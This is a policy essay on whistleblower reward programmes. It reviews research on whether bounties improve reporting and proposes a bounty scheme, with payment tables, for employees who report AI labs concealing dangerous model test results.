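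Useless tips can still do harm by making true reports fail. Givati's later article, *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), notes that an overloaded agency may drop a sound case. The less likely a true report is to succeed, the more the government has to offer people to make one. An agency that can't read all its tips may therefore gain more from hiring investigators than from raising its awards.

Governments can also punish people who knowingly make false reports. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017) argue in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that larger rewards need tougher penalties for fraudulent reports, and courts accurate enough to tell who is lying. If courts are often wrong, these penalties will also discourage honest people from reporting. That is a particular danger in AI safety, where a competent tester can sincerely misjudge a model.

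### Britain's change of mind

For a long time, private citizens in Britain could earn money by reporting offences, and for some it was almost a profession, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Theo Nyreröd Busting the Myths of Whistleblower Rewards*. Parliament abolished the system in 1951.

In 2014 a parliamentary committee asked Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, whether they should pay whistleblowers. The regulators advised against it. They argued that there was no empirical evidence yet that incentives increased the number or quality of reports to regulators, and worried that rewards would undermine internal reporting.

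Butler and colleagues call the regulators' claim about evidence incorrect, and Dyck and colleagues had already published their results four years earlier. The regulators could have argued more convincingly that the evidence came mostly from American health care and might not apply to British banks. American fines are often much larger, and a share of a small fine may not justify risking a career.

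Other British authorities have since moved towards rewards. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum payment for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In 2024 the head of the Serious Fraud Office called for paying whistleblowers. In November 2025 the tax authority, which already made smaller discretionary payments, introduced awards of 15 to 30% of the tax it collects in cases worth at least £1.5 million.

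### Whether payment displaces moral motives

Offering money may discourage people who would otherwise report a danger because it is the right thing to do, an effect psychologists call crowding out. They may start asking whether a report is likely to pay, and keep quiet if it isn't. They may also dislike profiting from a colleague's punishment, or fear that others will think them greedy.

None of the 26 relators in the pharmaceutical study said that the bounty had motivated them. They cited integrity, public safety, justice and fear of taking the blame. Only six had set out to file a qui tam suit. The others decided to file after seeing a lawyer about something else or after friends or family encouraged them. Kesselheim and colleagues warn that people may give interviewers answers that make them look good. All 26 had received money, so the study can't show whether they would have continued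 without it.

Butler and colleagues ran an experiment with 324 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, comparing people who were offered money for reporting with people who were not. Some students formed small firms, each with a manager and two employees, and others played members of the public. The manager could break the law to earn more for the firm, at a cost to the public. Employees decided in advance whether they would report this. Reporting cost them $2.50, but in half of the conditions they also received a $5 reward for it.

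The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the manager's conduct had cost them money, and whether the public could send whistleblowers a smiling or frowning face. The table gives the share of employees willing to report.

| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of the harm, no faces | 21% | 61% |
| Public unaware of the harm, faces allowed | 6% | 31% |
| Public aware of the harm, no faces | 25% | 19% |
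| Public aware of the harm, faces allowed | 22% | 55% |

The reward greatly increased reporting in three of the four settings. In the fourth, where the public knew about the harm but could not respond, it made no statistically significant difference. Butler and colleagues suggest that the reward may have crowded out a stronger moral motive there, though they had not designed the experiment to test this. Only 144 of the students decided whether to report, so each percentage is based on a small group.

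Members of the public were also more likely to send approving messages to whistleblowers who received a reward, which suggests that payment need not turn the public against a whistleblower. But the students knew that the manager had broken the rules, so they didn't have to decide whether to believe the whistleblower. The public does have to decide whether to believe a warning like Jacob Coxon's, and a financial interest could still count against him.

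*Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, a field experiment in Afghanistan, found that payment can discourage reporting. Stefano Fiorin asked 2,040 education ministry employees in 151 schools to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. Some were offered money for reporting an absence. Separately, some were told that their reports might lead to penalties. Among those told about penalties, 15% were willing to name an absent colleague without payment. Offering this group money cut reporting by 32%, to about 10%.

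Money increased reporting when the reports could not harm anyone. This suggests that people disliked being paid to hurt their colleagues, not payment itself. The payments did not make the reports less accurate.

In another experiment, Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg studied 166 graduate accounting students and found that the rules of a reward programme can discourage reports (ASIS International, *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation*, 2018). They argue that the prospect of a reward can replace a moral motive with a financial one, which then disappears if the case doesn't qualify for payment. They also found that a minimum threshold for rewards made people more likely to delay reporting (Hellegaard, 2017). Someone who discovers a fraud too small to produce a $1 million sanction has a reason to wait until it grows.

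Beri and Baker acknowledge that experiments conflict on whether rewards crowd out moral motives, but still judge that rewards do more good than harm. That seems right for serious corporate wrongdoing, because people who report it usually lose far more than the few dollars at stake in a laboratory experiment. In the pharmaceutical study, only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the industry after their case. The median relator received $3 million, yet the prevailing view was that the money had not been worth what they went through. Few people can accept such losses for moral reasons alone, however sincere they are, and a reward can make it possible for them to report.

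### What carries over to AI

Most of this research concerns conduct that an investigator can check against records such as invoices and attendance sheets. But a tester who warns that a model will help someone make a biological weapon is making a forecast, which may be impossible to check for years. Even then, the absence of an attack would not show that the tester was wrong, since a 10% risk usually doesn't come true.

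The findings about the quality of claims are less reassuring if investigators can't tell a sound forecast from a poor one, because true and false reports would succeed about equally often. In Givati's model, a careful company could then face nearly the same expected fine as a reckless one. If people made both kinds of report equally often, increasing the reward wouldn't help, because it would raise the chance of a fine for both companies alike. The problem would arise even if nobody lied, because a fine over a reporter's honest mistake costs a company as much as a fine over a lie.

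The findings should still apply to the parts of a safety report that someone can check quickly. The tester's report includes facts such as whether the company ran the test, what score the model got, who saw the result and what the company told the government. An investigator with access to the files could probably settle these in days. Whether the release is too dangerous is a separate judgement. Coxon's warning about a race between companies consisted almost entirely of such judgements, so the research gives little reason to think paying for similar warnings would produce good ones.

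The estimates of deterrence are also hard to apply to AI labs. Medicare processes huge numbers of claims, and listed companies publish accounts every quarter, so researchers can measure changes in behaviour. Very few companies develop frontier models, and a disaster might happen once or never. Rewards might deter these companies from hiding test results, but nobody could apply the 12 to 22% figure from accounting fraud to catastrophic risk.

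The evidence on internal reporting carries over better to AI, because it concerns whom employees choose to tell rather than what investigators can verify. AI employees may have even more reason to report internally first, because the company can stop a release within hours. However, AI companies already have good security reasons to restrict access to sensitive results. A large bounty would give them another reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason prompted a new restriction.

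Fiorin's result may matter more at an AI company than at most employers, because a report that delays a release or leads to a fine could lower the value of every colleague's shares. Some employees who would report for the sake of safety despite that loss might refuse to if they also stood to profit. A programme could let them decline the award or direct it to a charity.

The finding about delay also applies to AI labs, where waiting could do much more harm. An employee who waits for a fraud to pass a payment threshold increases the losses, but a court can order the company to repay them. If a tester waits for evidence that a model has caused enough harm to qualify for an award, some of that harm may be irreversible.

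## Designing a bounty for AI hazards

Existing bounties usually pay nothing to a tester who reports a dangerous model that their company released lawfully, because there is no fine to share. To fill that gap, a government would have to pay for information about the danger itself, which is harder to check than a false invoice. Few people have published designs for such a scheme.

### The published proposals

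Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. They studied 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, chosen at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The whistleblowers suffered retaliation in 57 to 67% of cases (the range allows for missing facts). At least a fifth unjustly lost their jobs, and at least four received death threats. Moral motives were much more common than financial ones, but only four people used a legal process that might have paid them.

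The lists favour famous cases, and Beri and Baker suspect that their figure of 13% for anonymous whistleblowers is too low because named people make better news stories. Retaliation probably also makes a case more newsworthy, so their retaliation rate may be too high.

Beri and Baker would pay whistleblowers at least the 10 to 30% of the sanction that the SEC pays, because AI employees may be giving up lucrative careers in a small industry. But the award should always be smaller than the sanction. Otherwise, a company and an employee could agree to break the law, pay the fine, collect the award and split the profit. Beri and Baker know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical.

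The website Extinction Bounties proposes a more radical law. Fines for developing unsafe AI would match the harm a catastrophe could do, and the first person to expose a violation would receive the entire fine. AI companies would have to insure themselves against these fines, so insurers would audit them closely and charge reckless ones more. The site suggests that even a fine equal to all the money in the world might be lenient for risking human extinction.

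Such fines would not produce equally large awards, because neither a company nor its insurer can pay more than it has. Giving the whistleblower the whole fine also removes Beri and Baker's safeguard against collusion. Insurance increases the risk of collusion, since a company and an employee could stage a violation and split the insurer's money. The site's definition of unsafe AI is deliberately vague, so investigators would struggle to tell true claims from false ones.

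The paper also treats suspicion among colleagues as an advantage. But safety teams need people to write down what went wrong, and people would write down less if any colleague could get rich by reporting it. The insurance idea is more promising, because an insurer that has to pay for violations has good reason to fund inspections.

### What a share of the fine would be worth

A bounty set as a share of the fine would be worth little under California's SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). A single fine of that size would also fall just short of the SEC's threshold for whistleblower awards.

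Legislators had considered larger fines. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York's law originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of computing, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. European fines for a large company can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

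The table shows what 10 to 30% of the largest fine would be worth, assuming computing costs of $500 million and annual company revenue of $5 billion.

| Law | Largest fine | Award | Average value with a one-in-ten chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 | $10,000 to $30,000 |
| SB 53 before the cut | $10 million | $1 million to $3 million | $100,000 to $300,000 |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $300,000 to $900,000 | $30,000 to $90,000 |
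| New York before the cut, later violation | $30 million | $3 million to $9 million | $300,000 to $900,000 |
| SB 1047, first violation | $50 million | $5 million to $15 million | $500,000 to $1.5 million |
| EU AI Act | $150 million | $15 million to $45 million | $1.5 million to $4.5 million |

A 30% award would replace the illustrative employee's $2 million in shares if the sanction were about $6.7 million. If the employee had only a one-in-ten chance of an award, the sanction would have to be about $67 million. That is 67 times the maximum fine under SB 53, and only the European fine is large enough.

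Even $67 million is a low estimate. If a lawyer takes a third of the award, the sanction has to be $100 million. If the employee also expects to wait five years, and values money 20% less for each year of waiting, the sanction has to be about $305 million. The chance of an award could also be below one in ten. According to Debevoise, the SEC under its current chair had brought only one AI-related fraud case by March 2026.

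These figures assume the employee would lose all their vested shares. Protecting that equity first would make a bounty much cheaper. If contracts or the law protect the vested shares, and the employee loses only two years of unvested grants and six months' salary, the loss is $700,000. The sanction needed to cover that loss would be about $2.3 million if the award were certain, or $23 million if the employee had a one-in-ten chance of receiving it.

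### What should earn the money

In the biological weapons example, the tester would collect a bounty for breaches of a legal duty only if the company had broken a rule, and a bounty for false safety statements only if the company had made one. SB 53 excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A bounty for concealed test results would cover more dangers, and claims would be fairly easy to check. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could compare that text with the tester's account.

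However, this duty covers only assessments a company makes under its own safety framework, and a company might run a potentially embarrassing test outside it. The bounty should therefore cover any serious test failure that the company knew about and hid from the government, whether or not the law required disclosure. If the company has already told the government, the tester has nothing new to report. The danger may be just as great, but officials then need the power to act, which a bounty can't give them.

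The broadest option is to pay for any hazard that independent experts confirm. This would reward the tester even if nobody had hidden anything, but it would also pay people for finding problems their employer was about to fix. Safety researchers already receive salaries for that work. It would be better to pay for concealed results, and to pay more when experts confirm the hazard.

### Who checks the claim

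Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives reports about AI to have technical experts on staff or readily available. The Institute for Law & AI suggests choosing an agency with experience handling sensitive information about AI security, such as the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

Investigators could use the company's files to establish whether the test took place, what it found and who knew. Technical experts would then repeat the test and judge the danger. The experts should not depend on the accused company for contracts or access to its models, though this requirement may rule out some of the best-qualified evaluators.

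The office would also need enough staff. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC's whistleblower office has only 30 to 50 people. At that size, it received roughly 500 to 830 tips per person in fiscal 2024.

An AI office would probably receive fewer reports, but each would take longer to check. If it received 500 a year and each took 80 hours to review fully, it would need about 24 full-time experts. If a two-hour check first eliminated nine out of ten reports, three experts could do the work. But two hours is not long to understand an unfamiliar safety test, so the check would wrongly reject some reports. Beri and Baker also propose an advice service to help people judge whether they have reasonable grounds before they file, which should improve the reports.

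### Who can claim, and whether they must tell the company first

The SEC excludes most compliance staff from awards, and Beri and Baker suggest that auditors may not need the full reward because they already have reasons to report wrongdoing. If an AI bounty excluded safety staff on the same grounds, it would leave out the people most likely to see a failed test. The exclusion would be particularly odd in California, where SB 53 protects only people with safety duties when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Everyone eligible for the bounty would have to report such a risk without that protection.

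Safety staff should qualify for a bounty if they report a hazard in writing and the company then conceals it, but not merely for finding the hazard. Outside evaluators should qualify on the same terms because, as Gitau and colleagues point out, they may see a company report its test results selectively. The evaluators' employers should not share the award, because a testing firm that could earn millions of dollars from a failed test would no longer be neutral.

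People who helped conceal a result may know the most about it. In Beri and Baker's sample, 20 to 33% of whistleblowers had taken part in the wrongdoing. The office could reduce awards to people who helped conceal a result, as the SEC does for participants in wrongdoing, and pay nothing to anyone who ordered the concealment.

Claiming a bounty could also weaken a whistleblower's legal protection, because an employer could tell a court that the whistleblower had acted for money. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect whistleblowers whatever their motive, and a bounty scheme should state this explicitly.

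Whistleblowers should normally tell the company, since it can stop a release faster than anyone else. But they shouldn't have to wait before telling the government. They could send the same written report to a named company officer and the government office on the same day, or skip the company if they reasonably expected it to destroy evidence.

### Keeping secrets safe

A reward for evidence gives employees a reason to copy confidential files. To reduce this incentive, the office should pay as much for a precise description as for a copied document. A tester could say when a test took place, where the results are and who received them. The office could then demand the file from the company. It would need legal power to make that demand, which a charity running a prize fund would not have.

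The company might alter or delete the file before the office asked for it. The tester could therefore give the office a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code calculated from its contents. The code reveals almost nothing about the contents, but investigators could use it to check whether the company had handed over the same file. The tester could also name colleagues who had seen the result, in case the company deleted the file.

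The office would have to keep reports secret. SB 53 exempts safety employees' reports from California's public-records law and requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. A bounty law should do the same, and give people legal immunity for confidentially reporting dangers that aren't illegal.

### Who pays when there is no fine

A levy on large AI developers could pay for awards without relying on fines. New York's new AI office will be able to charge developers fees to fund oversight, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Legislators would probably have to authorise the office to spend those fees on awards.

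Suppose a national fund paid five awards of $3 million and twenty of $250,000 each year, and spent another $10 million on staff and testing. A levy to cover the $30 million total, split equally among five large developers, would charge each $6 million a year. Gitau and colleagues put one company's annual spending on stock compensation at $6 billion, a thousand times that share. An office funded by a levy would also have no financial reason to prefer cases that produce large fines.

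Ganz and Koch suggest another source of money. They want companies that retaliate to pay fines based on revenue, ideally to the victim. Under Gitau and colleagues' proposed maximum of 1% of revenue, a company with $5 billion in revenue could owe one person $50 million. But this would pay people for suffering retaliation rather than for providing useful information, and someone with a weak report might try to get fired. The victim should receive full compensation, and most of any fine beyond that could go into the award fund.

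### Percentages, prizes, income and legal grants

A government could pay a percentage of the fine, a fixed prize or a replacement income, while charities could cover legal costs. Suppose the release broke no law, and the biological weapons tester reports a concealed result, loses their job and spends two years in a dispute. The table shows what each approach might provide.

| Type of payment | What the tester receives | When | Main weakness |
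|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the fine | Nothing | Never | Depends on a penalty |
| Fixed prize | $3 million | After experts confirm the danger | May attract invented claims |
| Income replacement | Up to $1.12 million | Monthly after dismissal | May attract people who expect to lose their jobs |
| Legal-defence grant | $20,000 to $200,000 in legal fees | Usually as bills arrive | Does not replace lost pay |

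Percentage-based awards can be enormous, but typical ones may be modest. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* says that a False Claims Act whistleblower can expect about $140,000 on average, a quarter of the example employee's annual pay. A fixed prize is more predictable, but the government has to choose the amount without knowing what the whistleblower will lose. The $3 million prize in the table would replace the employee's $2 million in shares after a lawyer took a third of it. Income replacement provides money when the whistleblower most needs it, but gives little to someone who keeps their job.

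Legal-defence grants already exist. AIWI lists three organisations that offer them to AI whistleblowers, along with free legal advice:

- LASST specialises in AI safety and covers only legal costs in the United States.
- Psst.org works internationally and can also pay for living expenses during proceedings, mental-health care and personal security. It can match workers who have similar concerns so that they can come forward together.
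- The Signals Network covers similar costs and also supports whistleblowers outside the technology industry.

The table's range of legal fees is AIWI's estimate for retaliation cases. AIWI also reports that income falls by an average of 7 to 10% a year in such cases, or about $39,000 to $56,000 for the example employee. The grants typically don't cover long-term living costs.

LASST doesn't require whistleblowers to prove financial need. They can use its money to fight retaliation, respond to subpoenas or hire technical experts, according to AIWI's *LASST*. LASST prefers to pay after someone has incurred a cost, but can pay in advance if necessary.

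These grants can help people who report dangers that break no law, and give them little reason to invent or exaggerate a claim because the whistleblower makes no profit. But each organisation decides case by case and can refuse, so an employee can't count on a grant before speaking up. LASST also requires that the whistleblower's main purpose be to protect the public interest, so someone who hopes for a $3 million prize might have to persuade it that the money was secondary.

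### How a bounty could go wrong

Suppose the tester would receive $3 million if managers ignored the warning and $100,000 if they acted on it. A clear memo has an 80% chance of persuading them, and a vague one has a 20% chance. If experts would later confirm the danger either way, the clear memo would earn the tester $680,000 on average and the vague one $2.42 million, so the tester would profit from being unpersuasive. Equal payments would remove this incentive, but the government would then pay safety staff for ordinary work. A standard form, with a copy to the government office, would make it harder to hide a warning in vague language.

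An employee could also create a hazard by weakening a safeguard or rigging a test so that the model fails. Repeating the test would expose some rigged results, but it might confirm a hazard the employee created. Investigators should therefore check who changed the model, the safeguards and the test before paying anyone.

Employees could also profit by withholding evidence until a lab commits more violations. If the bounty were 30% of the fine under New York's current law, reporting a first violation would earn up to $300,000. Waiting for a second could add another $900,000 if a court imposed the higher fine for later violations. Cutting the award for each week of delay would discourage this. Extinction Bounties' rule of paying only the first person to report would also help, unless the few people who knew about the problem agreed to wait and share the money.

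Employees could still collude even if the award is smaller than the fine. One could hide a test result, another could report it, and they could split the award while the company paid the fine. A prize funded by a levy isn't tied to the fine, so the company itself could also profit. If SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million led to a $3 million prize, a company could conspire with an employee and make $2 million. A large AI company is unlikely to risk its reputation for that, but two employees might take the risk. The office should hold back part of each award while it investigates who concealed the result, and prosecutors should treat collusion as fraud.

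If the reviewers were overloaded, even an honest, accurate report could take years to earn an award. A whistleblower who had to sell their home in the second year would gain much less from an award in the sixth. The office could reduce this harm by making a smaller initial payment as soon as it had confirmed the basic facts.

### A sample scheme

A legislature could combine several types of payment:

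1. The office pays $250,000 when it confirms that a company knew about a serious test failure and hid it from the government. It aims to decide within thirty days.
2. It raises the total to as much as $3 million if independent experts reproduce the result and find a substantial danger.
3. If the government collects a fine, the whistleblower can choose 30% of the fine instead, minus any award already paid.
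4. If the report leads the company to fix the problem or disclose it to the government, the whistleblower receives $100,000.
5. A dismissed whistleblower with a reasonable belief in the report receives their former pay during the review, for up to two years. The office subtracts these payments from any later award.
6. Awards fall by 10% for each week of unreasonable delay.
7. Anyone who rigs a test, creates a hazard to claim an award or publishes dangerous technical details receives nothing.

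Beri and Baker warn that an extreme policy could make AI companies more hostile to later rules, such as mandatory audits. The government could therefore begin by paying bounties for reports of concealed biological weapons tests, then add other dangers after a few years.

Suppose the tester reports a failed test to the company and the government office on March 1, a week before the planned release. The company says nothing to the government and releases the model. By the end of March, investigators have found the result in the company's files, and the office pays the tester $250,000.

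On April 15 the company dismisses the tester, who then receives about $46,700 a month, including the value of lost equity. Five months later, independent experts reproduce the result and recommend the full $3 million. The tester has already received about $483,000, so the office owes another $2.52 million. The tester would keep $2 million of the award if a lawyer took a third, or all $3 million if a legal-defence grant covered the fees.

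If the experts couldn't reproduce the result, the tester would keep the $250,000, because the company had still concealed a failed test. The tester would also keep the monthly payments if they had reasonably believed the report. If managers had instead delayed the release and fixed the model in March, the tester would have received $100,000 and probably kept their job.
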